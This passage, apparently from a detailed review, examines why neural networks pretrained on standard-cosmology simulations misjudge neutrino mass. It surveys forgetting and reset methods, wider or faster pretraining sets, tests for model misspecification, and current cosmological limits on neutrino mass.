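A gentler approach is to keep the old weights but make them easier to overwrite. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, proposed shrink-and-perturb, which changes every weight once, before the new training begins:

starting weight = λ × old weight + small random number

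The shrinkage factor λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1 and adding no random numbers gives ordinary fine-tuning, while setting it to 0 gives training from scratch.

Ash and Adams studied why training a network first on part of the data can hurt its accuracy, even when the old and new data agree. They trained some networks on half of an image collection and then on all of it, and others on the whole collection from the start. For a simple three-layer network, similar in kind to the one in the cosmology study, training on half first lowered accuracy from 39.4 to 36.1 percent. Both halves came from the same collection, so the network had no false association to undo.

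Some of the loss in the neutrino test could therefore be unrelated to σ8. The pattern of errors suggests otherwise, because the pretrained network did worse only on σ8 and Mν. Ash and Adams also found that pretraining often helped when new data were scarce and hurt when they were plentiful, the reverse of the neutrino result. But when the old and new images were very different, training from scratch was sometimes better at every amount of data.

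In their most relevant experiment, they trained a network on one image collection and then on varying fractions of another. With λ at 0.3, shrink-and-perturb did at least as well as both ordinary fine-tuning and training from scratch. That would be valuable in cosmology, where researchers may not know in advance whether pretraining will hurt.

Shrinking the weights might not work as well on a network that estimates quantities, because the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. Ignoring the constants added at each neuron, setting λ to 0.3 in a network with four layers of weights multiplies the final sums by 0.3⁴, or about 0.008. An image classifier can tolerate this because its answer depends only on which output is largest. The cosmology network would at first put every parameter close to the midpoint of its range. It would then have to recover the right scale for all six parameters, including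 those it had been estimating well, from a few neutrino simulations.

Shrinking also weakens every association equally, so small scales would still affect the estimate of σ8 more than large ones. In the toy example, setting λ to 0.3 cuts the error after one neutrino simulation from 0.22 to 0.13, but a fresh network's error is 0.10. Stronger shrinkage also lengthens training, because the network has more to relearn.

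Researchers can also keep the weights small throughout pretraining with weight decay, which shrinks them slightly at each step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), language models pretrained with stronger decay did better after fine-tuning, and performance before fine-tuning only imperfectly predicted performance after it. Krishnaraj and colleagues already used weight decay and let an automatic search set its strength, presumably to minimize the error on ΛCDM. They could instead choose the strength that gives the lowest error after fine-tuning on neutrinos, which would take more training runs but no more simulations.

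### Suppressing the weakest features

Batch spectral shrinkage was designed specifically to prevent negative transfer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer*, found that the weaker features of a pretrained image network were the least useful for new tasks. Their method works during fine-tuning:

1. Take a batch of 48 examples and record the features that the network computes for each.
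2. Break this table of features down into independent patterns and measure the strength of each (its singular value).
3. Add a small penalty to the training error, equal to 0.001 times the square of the weakest pattern's strength.

Over many batches, the penalty makes the weakest patterns fade. It takes almost no extra computing, and it helped most when data were scarce. On a collection of car images, accuracy rose from 36.8 to 40.6 percent with 15 percent of the training images, but only from 87.2 to 87.6 percent with all of them. In a separate test with two tasks learned in sequence, accuracy on the new task rose from 97.4 to 98.0 percent, while accuracy on the old one fell slightly, from 96.6 to 96.5 percent.

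The neutrino failure also occurs when data are scarce, but the association that causes it is probably not weak, because small scales strongly influenced the pretrained network's estimate of σ8. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that networks learn each task disproportionately through the strongest directions in their weights. If the association is stored in those directions, batch spectral shrinkage would leave it mostly intact.

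The penalty could even remove useful features. Telling heavy neutrinos from a low σ8 depends on subtle differences between large and small scales. ΛCDM pretraining didn't train the network to strengthen features that capture these differences, so any such features might be weak enough for the penalty to suppress.

The method has not helped every kind of network. When Jiang and colleagues adapted it to their language model, the model averaged 38.9 percent accuracy, compared with 39.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

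### Resetting parts of the network

Some methods erase selected parts of the network and let it relearn them. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave networks thousands of image tasks in a row, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of object. The networks reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little or no better than a much simpler linear model.

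The researchers prevented this decline with continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least-used neurons to random values at every training step. In another test, they added image categories five at a time until there were 100. An ordinary network finished 5 percent less accurate than one retrained from scratch. Shrink-and-perturb reduced this gap, and continual backpropagation eliminated it. An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that the method also worked on a regression task, in which the network estimates a number, as networks do in cosmology.

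This kind of decline builds up slowly, and the cosmology network changes tasks only once. In the test with 100 categories, earlier training helped until about the 40th. Part of the decline comes from neurons that stop responding, and the cosmology network's neurons are less likely to do so because they pass on a fifth of any negative sum. Most importantly, the neurons that tie small scales to σ8 are probably among the most active, so a method that resets idle neurons would miss them. Resetting idle neurons might still help by making them available for learning about neutrino mass.

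In *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026) tested a single reset just before fine-tuning, which is closer to the neutrino case. They reset the 5, 10 or 25 percent of weights closest to zero and chose the new values in one of four ways. They compared the best of these 12 versions with ordinary fine-tuning on three networks and three image collections.

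The smallest network had about 500,000 weights, close to the largest size allowed in the cosmology study, and its results were the least consistent. For this network, the best version of the method raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on textures and 0.5 on fruit, but lowered it by 0.7 on brain scans. The two larger networks gained between 0.15 and 0.9 points. Only four of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, even though picking the best of 12 versions favors the method. Replacing weights with larger random numbers consistently worsened the results.

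The reset takes almost no computing. Because weights near zero barely affect the output, the reset should do little damage to what the network has learned about the other parameters, but it would probably also leave the σ8 rule in place.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, address this trade-off directly: a mild reset does little for new learning, and an aggressive one erases useful knowledge. They replace each layer's table of weights, W, with the closest table in which every direction has the same strength:

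W_new = W (WᵀW)^(−1/2)

Their approximation of this formula adds less than 1 percent to training time. They report that in tests on images, language and simulated control, it did better than both standard resets and continued training without a reset.

FIRE brings weak directions up to the level of strong ones, whereas batch spectral shrinkage weakens the faintest patterns further. FIRE is therefore the more promising of the two for neutrinos, because the σ8 rule would no longer dominate and the subtle differences between scales would count for more. But FIRE would also flatten the strong directions that help with other parameters, such as the large-scale pattern for Ωm that survived fine-tuning in the study. Han and colleagues assume that the old data remain available during the new training, so the network can recover what the reset disturbs. Krishnaraj and colleagues fine-tuned on neutrino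 simulations alone, and 50 of those might not be enough to repair the damage.

### Building forgetting into pretraining

Forgetting can also be part of pretraining, to make the network better at relearning. In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) tried this on a language model trained on English. Every 1,000 updates, they reset only the first layer, which turns pieces of words into numbers, to keep the other layers from depending on one particular version of it.

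They then taught the model new languages by retraining the first layer on only five million word pieces of each. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy across the languages was 62.7 percent with the resets and 53.3 percent without them. Thai improved the most, from 35.3 to 59.7 percent. Accuracy fell slightly in Vietnamese, and from 86.1 to 85.1 percent in English.

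In cosmology, researchers could regularly reset the output layer during ΛCDM pretraining, so that the hidden layers do not become tuned to one way of turning features into parameters. They would have to pretrain the network again, which takes a few core hours per attempt, but could reuse the same simulations. The resets would probably make the network slightly less accurate on the standard parameters.

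The resets would not add the missing physics, however. The language experiment worked because much of what the model learned from English also applies to other languages, but ΛCDM simulations contain nothing about massive neutrinos.

### A test that needs no new simulations

Shrink-and-perturb would be the easiest of these methods to try. Researchers could take the network pretrained on the marked spectrum and fine-tune it with λ set to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. They would repeat this with different numbers of neutrino simulations and record the errors on σ8 and Mν separately. With the full training set of 1,400 simulations and 100 trial settings for each λ, the work would take at most about 60 core hours, much less than a single simulation takes.

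Shrink-and-perturb would be worthwhile only if it did better than training one network with pretraining and one without, then using the better network for each cosmological parameter. In Ash and Adams's pretraining experiment, it performed at least as well as the better of the two starting points. If it only matched the better one here, the sole benefit would be not having to train a second small network.

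All the parameters affect the spectrum at once, so a network that has already learned how Ωm, h and ns change it should isolate the effect of neutrino mass more easily. If shrinking could loosen the σ8 rule while preserving what the network has learned about the other parameters, it might estimate Mν better than either of the other two networks. None of the experiments on images or language shows whether this would happen.

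Choosing how much the network should forget also takes neutrino simulations, because researchers have to compare values of λ on simulations it has not trained on. A team that can run only 50 for training is unlikely to have hundreds more for this comparison, and with a few dozen it could easily pick the wrong λ by chance.

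## Would training on a wider range of physics from the start avoid the problem?

Wider training should remove the bias, because a network that trains on massive neutrinos from the start has little to undo in fine-tuning. It would not add information that the spectrum lacks, and it would save computing only if the wider pretraining set took little computing to make. Nobody appears to have tested the idea directly by pretraining on several kinds of new physics and then fine-tuning on another, so the evidence comes from related problems.

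### What the network would learn instead

In the toy example with two signals, s = σ − ν and l = σ + noise, the network estimates σ as a × s + b × l. The two weights must add up to about 1 to get the scale of σ right. The remaining error comes from neutrinos and noise:

mean squared error = a² × N + b² × E

Here N is the average of ν² in universes with massive neutrinos, and E is the average squared noise. If a share f of the training simulations includes massive neutrinos, the best weight on the small scales is

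a = E / (f × N + E)

Without neutrino simulations, f is 0 and a is 1, which is the rule that caused the problem. In the table, E is assumed to be a hundredth of N.

| Training set | Share with neutrino mass | Weight on small scales | Typical error on σ when neutrinos have mass, relative to the neutrino effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 ΛCDM runs | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 ΛCDM runs and 50 neutrino runs | 0.2% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
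| 22,000 ΛCDM runs and 1,400 neutrino runs | 6% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neutrino runs only | 100% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The exact values depend on the invented noise level, but they suggest that a modest share of neutrino runs could provide most of the benefit. Cosmologists could try the third row with existing simulations by training one network on both collections together and setting Mν to zero for the ΛCDM runs. With only 50 neutrino runs, they could give each one more weight in training, but the network might then memorize them.

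### What no training can recover

Even with the best weights, the mean squared error is N × E / (N + E). If the noise is as large as the neutrino effect (E = N), wider training halves the error compared with relying on small scales alone. If E is nine times N, it removes only a tenth of the error. The remaining error comes from the degeneracy, and even a perfectly trained network would have it.

For real neutrinos, the range of scales matters. *Neutrino mass from Cosmology* (2012) explains that neutrinos put a step in the power spectrum, which no combination of other parameters would imitate if cosmologists could measure it well from k = 0.01 to k = 1 h per megaparsec. Over a narrower range, the step looks like a change of slope, which other parameters can also cause. The input in the JCAP study starts low enough, at k = 0.0089, but only reaches 0.5.

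In *Primordial non-Gaussianity*, Calles, Contardo and colleagues (2025) show how much a degeneracy can worsen the estimates of a model that never trained on ΛCDM alone. They trained models from scratch to estimate fNL, first with Ωm and σ8 fixed and then with both varying. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in fNL that the estimates capture. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

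| Type of fNL | Input | R² with Ωm and σ8 fixed (2,000 simulations) | R² with both varying (6,000 simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Power spectrum and bispectrum | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Local | Statistics of clumps, loops and cavities | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Equilateral | Power spectrum and bispectrum | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Equilateral | Statistics of clumps, loops and cavities | 0.85 | 0.09 |

The bispectrum measures how waves of different lengths line up in threes, so these inputs contain more information than the ordinary power spectrum. The models still lost most of their accuracy, even with three times as many simulations. In the last row, the typical error on fNL rose from 59 to 142, while always answering the midpoint would give 144. Calles and colleagues attribute the loss to all three parameters raising the number of massive halos. They suggest using limits on Ωm and σ8 from earlier observations,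 which adds information instead of changing the training.

Covering more theories can also introduce new degeneracies. *On the road to percent accuracy VI* (2021) considers a universe in which dark energy interacts with dark matter and neutrinos have a summed mass of 0.1 eV. The closest match without the interaction has a summed neutrino mass of 0.12 eV. A network trained on both possibilities should therefore be less certain about neutrino mass than one trained without the interaction. The added uncertainty would be correct if the interaction is a real possibility.

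### The price of a wider pretraining set

If researchers ran thousands of accurate simulations with varying neutrino mass for pretraining, they could use them to train a network on neutrinos directly, so pretraining would save no computing time. Running 22,000 such simulations would take roughly 23 million core hours, compared with 1.5 million for the full training set of 1,400.

Researchers could avoid this in two ways. They could use the wider training set to prepare for another extension, such as modified gravity, where neutrino mass also varies, or they could make the set with a much faster method.

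In the first case, many projects could share the computing time, but each added parameter makes the space of possible universes harder to cover. Spread evenly across five parameters, 22,000 simulations would give about 7.4 steps along each parameter's range. Keeping the same spacing would take about 160,000 simulations with six parameters and 1.2 million with seven. Networks can interpolate between simulations, so they need far fewer, but the number still grows as parameters are added.

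Pretraining may also save less computing time for modified gravity than the earlier estimates suggest. *MG-NECOLA* (Orjuela-Quintana, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) puts a full f(R) run with massless neutrinos at about 500 CPU hours, which is close to the estimate for a standard ΛCDM run, not ten times as much. If that figure is right, the case for pretraining is hardly better for modified gravity than for neutrinos.

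Training on many theories can also make a network less sensitive to each one. Mancarella, Kennedy and Bose (2020), in *Seeking New Physics in Cosmology with Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a network from the start to sort power spectra into five classes: ΛCDM, f(R) gravity, a second modified-gravity theory, dark energy with a different pressure, and random deviations. It was right about 95 percent of the time. But a network trained only to separate ΛCDM from f(R) set tighter limits on f(R), detecting values of fR0 around 10⁻⁸. *Classifying Modified Gravity and Dark Energy Theories with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) later added massive neutrinos and the effects of gas. Both studies could cover so many theories because they calculated the spectra instead of running a new simulation for each example.

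Researchers must also decide what physics to include, and a network trained on a wide set of simulations is reliable only within the range that set covers. *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (2026) describes a network that estimated Ωm to within about 0.035 on simulations like those it had trained on, but its error was 3.8 times as large on a new collection. Most of the extra error came from simulations whose number of galaxies lay outside the training range.

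Training on the wider model from the start is already workable for a single, modest extension. To train their networks in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results*, Thomsen, Bucko and colleagues (2025) made more than a million simulated observations of universes in which dark energy's w could vary. The training had no ΛCDM-only stage, so the networks had no assumption that w equals −1 to unlearn.

### Adding neutrinos to fast simulations

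The faster route is more promising for neutrinos. In their lensing study, Saoulis and colleagues pretrained on random maps generated from a power spectrum that a formula-based program calculates. Neutrino mass is another input to such a program, so varying it takes almost no extra computing. However, the maps match the power spectrum but not the detailed shapes that gravity produces, so they may not reproduce the voids that the marked spectrum emphasizes.

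For the ordinary power spectrum, researchers can skip the maps and use an emulator, a program trained on simulations to predict the spectrum for any chosen parameters. *Ten-dimensional neural network emulator for the nonlinear matter power spectrum* (2025) covers ten parameters, including physics beyond ΛCDM. Another emulator, FREmu, covers f(R) gravity and neutrino mass together, and Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues describe it as more than 95 percent accurate. An error approaching 5 percent would be nearly as large as the 6 percent loss of power from neutrinos of 0.1 eV, so a network pretrained on FREmu's spectra would still need accurate simulations for fine-tuning.

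MG-NECOLA itself corrects fast simulations of f(R) gravity. It takes the particle positions from an approximate run and adds a learned adjustment:

corrected position = position in the fast run + learned correction

Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues used 100 pairs of fast and full simulations, all with massless neutrinos and the same standard parameters, and trained their network on 70 of them. They kept those parameters fixed so that the network would learn only the effects of modified gravity and would not need a huge training set. They then applied the network to ΛCDM universes with massive neutrinos. The size of the density waves was within 1 percent of the full simulation's for a summed neutrino mass of 0.1 eV, 2 percent for 0.2 eV and 4 percent for 0.4 eV.

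MG-NECOLA has a much easier task than the network in the JCAP study, so this result doesn't show that networks in general can handle neutrinos without having trained on them. Researchers give the fast program the neutrino mass, and its output already includes most of the resulting loss of structure. The network only has to correct errors in how particles move locally, which are similar with and without neutrinos. It doesn't have to distinguish heavy neutrinos from a low σ8 as the cause of a smooth universe. That is harder because one spectrum can fit many combinations of parameters, whereas a given set of starting conditions leads to one final universe.

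The method also needs a reasonable starting point. In two simulated universes with both f(R) gravity and heavier neutrinos (0.27 and 0.62 eV), the fast program broke down and the network recovered only part of the missing structure.

Still, a tool like this could produce a wide pretraining set. Each corrected simulation takes about 1,000 seconds of CPU time and 180 seconds of GPU time, so 22,000 of them would need about 6,100 CPU hours and 1,100 GPU hours. The main concern is accuracy, because errors of 1 to 4 percent in wave size mean errors of about 2 to 8 percent in power. By the standard rule of thumb, the larger error could be up to a third of the loss of power that the neutrinos cause.

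### When the fast simulations are wrong

Errors in fast simulations can introduce a new bias in place of the old one. Calles and colleagues used a fast program to make 22,410 halo catalogs, which took about one CPU hour each on average. They trained networks on some of these to estimate local fNL, then tested them on full Quijote simulations without fine-tuning.

Networks that used only the power spectrum worked well. When the researchers added the bispectrum, the estimates were too high because of wave combinations that included scales smaller than k = 0.1 h per megaparsec. Restricting the input to the most massive halos roughly halved this offset. Networks that used another summary, a count of clumps, loops and cavities at each scale, were reliable only for halos of at least 200 particles. The researchers suspect that the fast program spreads particles out too much within halos, so the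 halo-finding software splits large halos and underestimates small ones.

That is a concern for the neutrino problem, where small scales carry much of the information. The approach could still work, because fine-tuning on accurate simulations may correct the bias, as it did in Yamamoto and Bayer's tests with ΛCDM parameters.

Another option is the method from Thiele and colleagues, which keeps both kinds of simulation in use. After a first stage of training on the fast set, a second stage minimizes three errors together:

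total error = L₁ + α × L₂ + β × L₃

L₁ is the error on accurate simulations. For L₂, a second network translates the features of each fast simulation into those of an accurate one, and L₂ rises if the translation is poor or leads to the wrong parameters. L₃ measures disagreement with the first-stage network. α and β control how much weight the fast simulations get. The method can use any number of simulation types, so it could in principle combine formula-based, fast and full neutrino runs.

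The cosmology test covered only ΛCDM. Using ΛCDM runs as the "fast" set for neutrinos could backfire, because L₃ would reward agreement with a network that had learned the misleading rule for σ8. To avoid this, neutrino mass would also have to vary in the fast set.

A simpler option is to mix simulations and train on them all equally. *Simulation-based inference from the Lyman-alpha forest 1D power spectrum with CAMELS* (2026) does this for hydrogen gas between galaxies, because networks trained on one model of galaxy formation had trouble with another. Its training set has 475 simulations from each of two models, to favor patterns they share. For neutrinos, the mixture would have to preserve the differences between simulations, because the network has to measure neutrino mass.

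### Pretraining on something other than cosmology

A network could also avoid the misleading rule by learning no cosmology at all in pretraining. Mikuni, Elsharkawy and Nachman (2025), in *Omnicosmos*, started with a network that had trained on a billion jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. Jets and halo catalogs are both sets of points in space, so the researchers could keep more than 99.9 percent of the weights. They fine-tuned the network to estimate Ωm and σ8 from the positions of up to 5,000 halos or galaxies. These are the R² scores with the full training sets:

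| Starting point | CAMELS-SAM, 600 simulations: Ωm | CAMELS-SAM: σ8 | Quijote, 19,651 simulations: Ωm | Quijote: σ8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.838 | 0.868 |
| Particle jets, all weights adjustable | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.849 | 0.871 |
| Particle jets, main layers frozen | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.844 | 0.871 |
| Random clouds of points, main layers frozen | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.829 | 0.855 |

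Pretraining on jets helped at every training set size on CAMELS-SAM. But the advantage nearly vanished when training used all the Quijote simulations, and for σ8 it was no larger than the uncertainty.

Freezing the main layers did no harm here, although it was the worst design in the JCAP study. A likely reason is that features learned from particle jets describe how points are arranged without tying any arrangement to σ8. But having no wrong physics to unlearn is not enough. A network pretrained on the random clouds, which contained no physics, could not estimate σ8 when given 100 Quijote simulations and predicted the average value instead.

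*Borrowed Models & Synthetic Pre-Training* (Wu, Mikuni and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the earlier study, found weaker support for pretraining on jets. It compared several kinds of pretraining on the same two collections. With the two largest training sets, no kind of pretraining beat random weights. With 100 simulations, only pretraining on 50,000 artificial point patterns consistently matched or beat random weights. These patterns came from a log-normal distribution, a simple random model that roughly resembles the distribution of matter. The same method was best with 48 simulations. The network pretrained on a billion jets generally matched or beat random weights with 48 simulations, but pretraining on a different jet collection was among the worst options.

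Neither study fine-tuned on new physics, so it is unclear from them whether these starting points would help with neutrino mass. Log-normal patterns are the better candidate because they did best with scarce data and researchers can generate them from power spectra that already include neutrinos. The natural test is to pretrain a network on these patterns with varying Mν, fine-tune it on 50 full neutrino simulations with the marked spectrum as input, and compare its errors on Mν and σ8 with those of a network trained from scratch.

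## Would such a network miss new physics in real observations?

The study does not show that such a network would miss new physics in real observations. Krishnaraj and colleagues measured how far each network's estimates were from the true values in simulated universes. They used no telescope data and did not test whether a network could tell a universe with new physics from one without it. Their networks also gave one best estimate per parameter, without an uncertainty range. Lee nevertheless writes that the AI's reliance on what it had learned caused it to "miss potential clues that hinted at physics beyond the standard model."

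Such a network could miss new physics, but for neutrinos the more basic obstacle is that even the best networks in the study, pretrained or not, were too imprecise to detect the masses that current observations still allow.

### When a worse estimate becomes a missed discovery

To claim to have detected neutrino mass, cosmologists must show that massless neutrinos would rarely produce such a high mass estimate. They might set a threshold that the estimate would exceed in only 5 percent of universes with massless neutrinos. If neutrinos do have mass but the estimate falls below the threshold, the test fails to detect that mass.

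The table shows how often such a test would succeed if a network's errors followed a bell curve of the same width at every mass. An error of 0.017 eV is the theoretical limit that Massara and colleagues calculated for the marked spectrum. The best network in the study had an error of about 0.19 eV, and 0.22 eV represents a network that pretraining has made worse.

| True summed mass | Detected with an error of 0.017 eV | Detected with an error of 0.19 eV | Detected with an error of 0.22 eV |
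|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 eV | 97% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.1 eV | Over 99% | 13% | 12% |
| 0.3 eV | Over 99% | 47% | 39% |
| 0.5 eV | Over 99% | 84% | 73% |

For heavy neutrinos, a worse estimate leads to more missed detections. At 0.06 eV it makes almost no difference, because both of the less precise networks miss about nine universes in ten.

Real errors would not follow this pattern exactly. A network trained to minimize mean squared error tends to give estimates too close to the middle of the range, so researchers would have to set the threshold by running the network on simulated universes with massless neutrinos. Mean squared error also doesn't show the direction of a mistake, because squaring removes the sign. A network that still attributes part of the neutrino effect to a low σ8 would underestimate neutrino mass and miss detections, while one that overcorrects would produce false detections.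 The preprint doesn't report which error occurred.

Researchers could test this largely with existing simulations. The ΛCDM collection's test share contains about 4,900 universes with massless neutrinos, enough to set a separate threshold for the pretrained network and the one trained from scratch. Researchers could then use the 300 held-out universes with massive neutrinos to measure how often each network's mass estimate is consistent with zero. Only about 27 of those have a summed mass below 0.1 eV, so a precise answer for light neutrinos would require more simulations. The two collections would also have to match in other respects, or a network might respond to noise from the extra neutrino particles instead of the neutrinos' physical effect.

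A network that returns a full probability distribution allows a further check, which *Implicit Likelihood Inference of the Neutrino Mass Hierarchy from Cosmological Data* (2025) applies to networks that estimate neutrino masses. For each of 1,000 test cases, the researchers drew 400 values from the network's distribution and counted how many were below the true value. If the distributions are right, every count from 0 to 400 is equally likely. A network that regularly underestimated neutrino mass would produce too many high counts.

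### Physics that nobody has simulated

Fine-tuning can teach a network only about physics that someone has put into a simulation. If the real universe contains something else, the network still returns its usual six numbers, and the unknown effect shows up as errors in them. Unlearning wouldn't help, because erasing the old rule for σ8 adds no information about an effect missing from the training data. A network trained from scratch has the same limitation.

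The estimates might not even look strange, because the study's output function keeps them all inside the training range. The network cannot output a summed neutrino mass below 0.01 eV or above 1 eV, whatever the input spectrum.

Analysts therefore need separate tests for *model misspecification*, which means that no choice of parameters in the simulator could have produced the observed data. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, describes two that they can run before training any network to estimate parameters:

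- Plot the range of each summary number across the training simulations, and check that the observed value falls inside it. This is quick, but it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.
- Train a second network to learn p(x), the probability density of the simulated data, and calculate it for the observation. If p(x) is far lower than for all the training simulations, the simulator is probably wrong.

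Cosmologists have only one universe to observe. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) argues that with a single observation, analysts can be confident of misspecification only if the data lie outside the range the simulator could plausibly produce. New physics whose effects match those of some combination of known parameters stays within that range, so these tests miss it.

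Anomaly tests can miss new physics that resembles standard physics, which is a serious gap because pretrained networks did worst in those cases. With the ordinary power spectrum, a large set of ΛCDM simulations probably contains a close match for many universes with light neutrinos, so the test would not flag them. The marked spectrum separates neutrino mass from σ8 better, which gives the test a better chance of detecting them.

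Posterior predictive checks can catch some of these mistakes. Analysts draw sets of parameters from the network's probability distribution, simulate a universe for each, and see whether the real data look typical of the results. Thiele notes that a mismatch can mean that the simulator is wrong or that the network learned badly. If a pretrained network mistook heavy neutrinos for a low σ8, the simulated universes should have the wrong marked spectrum, even though the simulator was fine. However, the check takes a lot of computing. At roughly 1,060 core hours per neutrino run, 100 simulated universes would need about 106,000.

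### How well anomaly tests work

Simulations of galaxy formation provide a realistic test because different programs treat gas, stars and black holes differently, and nobody knows which is right. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows* (2025) used maps from one program, Astrid, as the standard. The researchers trained a network to summarize each map at a chosen level of smoothing, then calculated how probable the summary was under Astrid, averaged over all its parameters. Maps from two other programs, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, became easier to distinguish from Astrid's as smaller scales were included.

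Anomalies are easiest to see at small scales, but the pretrained network also confused the neutrino mass Mν with σ8 there. Excluding these scales to prevent the confusion would make it harder to notice that the simulations are wrong.

A larger, blind test is under way. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that uses simulated maps of gravitational lensing, with one phase for estimating parameters and another for detecting anomalies. For the anomaly phase, the organizers made some of the test maps under different physical assumptions. Entrants receive no examples of these maps and no description of what changed. Their programs must give each map a score, which is higher the less the map resembles the training data.

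The organizers then set a cutoff that wrongly flags a chosen share of ordinary maps, and count how many of the altered maps it catches. They repeat this for 100 false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 5 percent:

score = (1/100) Σ (share of altered maps caught at each false-alarm rate)

Perfect detection scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.01. This score is close to the measurement missing from the JCAP study because it counts missed anomalies instead of averaging parameter errors. Submissions were open until October 2026, and the organizers have not yet published the results.

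### How heavy neutrinos can still be

Laboratory experiments set a minimum for neutrino mass. Neutrinos change from one kind to another as they travel, at rates that depend on the differences between their squared masses. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum summed mass at 0.059 eV if two of the three neutrinos are light and one is heavier (the normal ordering), and at about 0.1 eV if two are heavy and one is light (the inverted ordering). The laboratory upper limit is much higher, at 1.35 eV based on the KATRIN experiment, as cited in *Negative Masses and Spatial Curvature* (Pulido-Hernández and Cervantes-Cota, 2026).

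Cosmology sets much tighter upper limits, which have dropped quickly. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) gives 0.12 eV for an earlier galaxy survey combined with the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the oldest light in the universe. Data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) and the CMB later lowered this to 0.064 eV. Adame and colleagues added newer CMB data and DESI's measurements of distant hydrogen gas. Their 95 percent limits depend heavily on how they treat dark energy.

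| Assumption about dark energy | DESI and CMB | DESI, CMB and supernovae |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, as in ΛCDM | Below 0.059 eV | Below 0.065 eV |
| Changes over time | Below 0.166 eV | Below 0.128 eV |

If dark energy is constant, the upper limit on the sum of neutrino masses is almost equal to the laboratory minimum. But the limit also depends on which masses the analysis allows. *Constraints on the Sum of Neutrino Masses* (2026) finds a limit of 0.052 eV, below the laboratory minimum, when every mass down to zero is allowed. The limit rises to 0.092 eV when only the masses permitted by laboratory results are allowed.

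The study's simulations spread the summed neutrino mass evenly over a far wider range, from 0.01 to 1 eV. Only about 100 of the 2,000 simulations have a summed mass below 0.059 eV, so a training set of 50 would contain two or three of them. The networks therefore learned about neutrinos mostly from simulated universes that current data exclude, and their typical error of 0.19 eV is larger than any limit in the table.

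This comparison puts the networks at a slight disadvantage because they received only one spectrum from one simulated box. Galaxy surveys also constrain neutrino mass poorly without CMB data. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports an average of 0.23 eV from its power spectrum analysis, with an uncertainty range that extends almost to zero. Adding CMB data to the full analysis lowers the upper limit to 0.059 eV.

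The tight limits also depend less than one might expect on the effect the JCAP networks had to recognize, the small-scale cutoff that fast-moving neutrinos should produce. Pulido-Hernández and Cervantes-Cota note that galaxy surveys have not yet detected this cutoff. Cosmologists instead rely on how neutrinos alter the expansion of the universe and the bending of CMB light. Adame and colleagues expect DESI's next analysis of galaxy clustering to add information about the small-scale effect.

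### Why some fits prefer a negative mass

When cosmologists let neutrino mass take any value, including negative ones, ΛCDM fits the data best with a mass below zero. Nobody in these papers thinks neutrinos really have negative mass. Kıbrıs, Elbers and colleagues (2026), in *Negative neutrino mass or negative dark energy?*, treat the result as a sign that something is wrong with the model or the data. They find that it disagrees with the minimum mass from laboratory experiments by up to about 3σ, a gap that chance would produce about 0.3 percent of the time.

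A negative mass in these fits reverses the usual effects of neutrinos:

effect of −m = −(effect of +m)

If neutrinos of 0.1 eV remove 6 percent of the small-scale power, then a mass of −0.1 eV adds 6 percent.

Part of the preference comes from a subtraction. CMB data measure the amounts of cold dark matter and ordinary matter, while galaxy distances help measure the total. Whatever is left over should be neutrinos. In simplified form,

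Mν ≈ 93.14 eV × (total matter − cold dark matter − ordinary matter)

where each amount is a share of the universe's energy density multiplied by h². In the CMB fit that Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling geometry & growth in cosmic neutrino mass constraints*, use, cold dark matter and ordinary matter add up to 0.1424. Neutrinos of 0.06 eV would add only 0.0006, less than half a percent. If the galaxy data put the total just 1 percent below 0.1424, the subtraction gives a mass of −0.13 eV.

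To find the source of the problem, Ge and colleagues replaced real measurements with artificial ones that agreed perfectly with a chosen ΛCDM universe. When they chose the universe that best fits the CMB, replacing the DESI data removed most of the preference for a low mass. When they chose the one that best fits the CMB and DESI data together, replacing any single data set made little difference. They conclude that the main cause is a disagreement of slightly under 3σ between DESI and the CMB, and that neither is clearly wrong. The disagreement could be due to chance, an undetected error or new physics.

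Other researchers have proposed more specific causes:

- **More scattering of CMB light.** Some of this light bounced off electrons after the first stars and galaxies ionized the surrounding hydrogen. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) finds that if more of it scattered than cosmologists think, the data prefer a positive neutrino mass. The universe would then have started with stronger ripples, leaving room for neutrinos to damp them. But Adame and colleagues find that the required amount conflicts with the Planck satellite's measurements of the light's polarization.
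- **Different dark energy.** Kıbrıs and colleagues tried a cosmological constant that was negative in the distant past and later switched to positive. The preferred mass moved from −0.075 eV to 0.055 eV, close to the laboratory minimum. This was not the model with the strongest overall statistical support.
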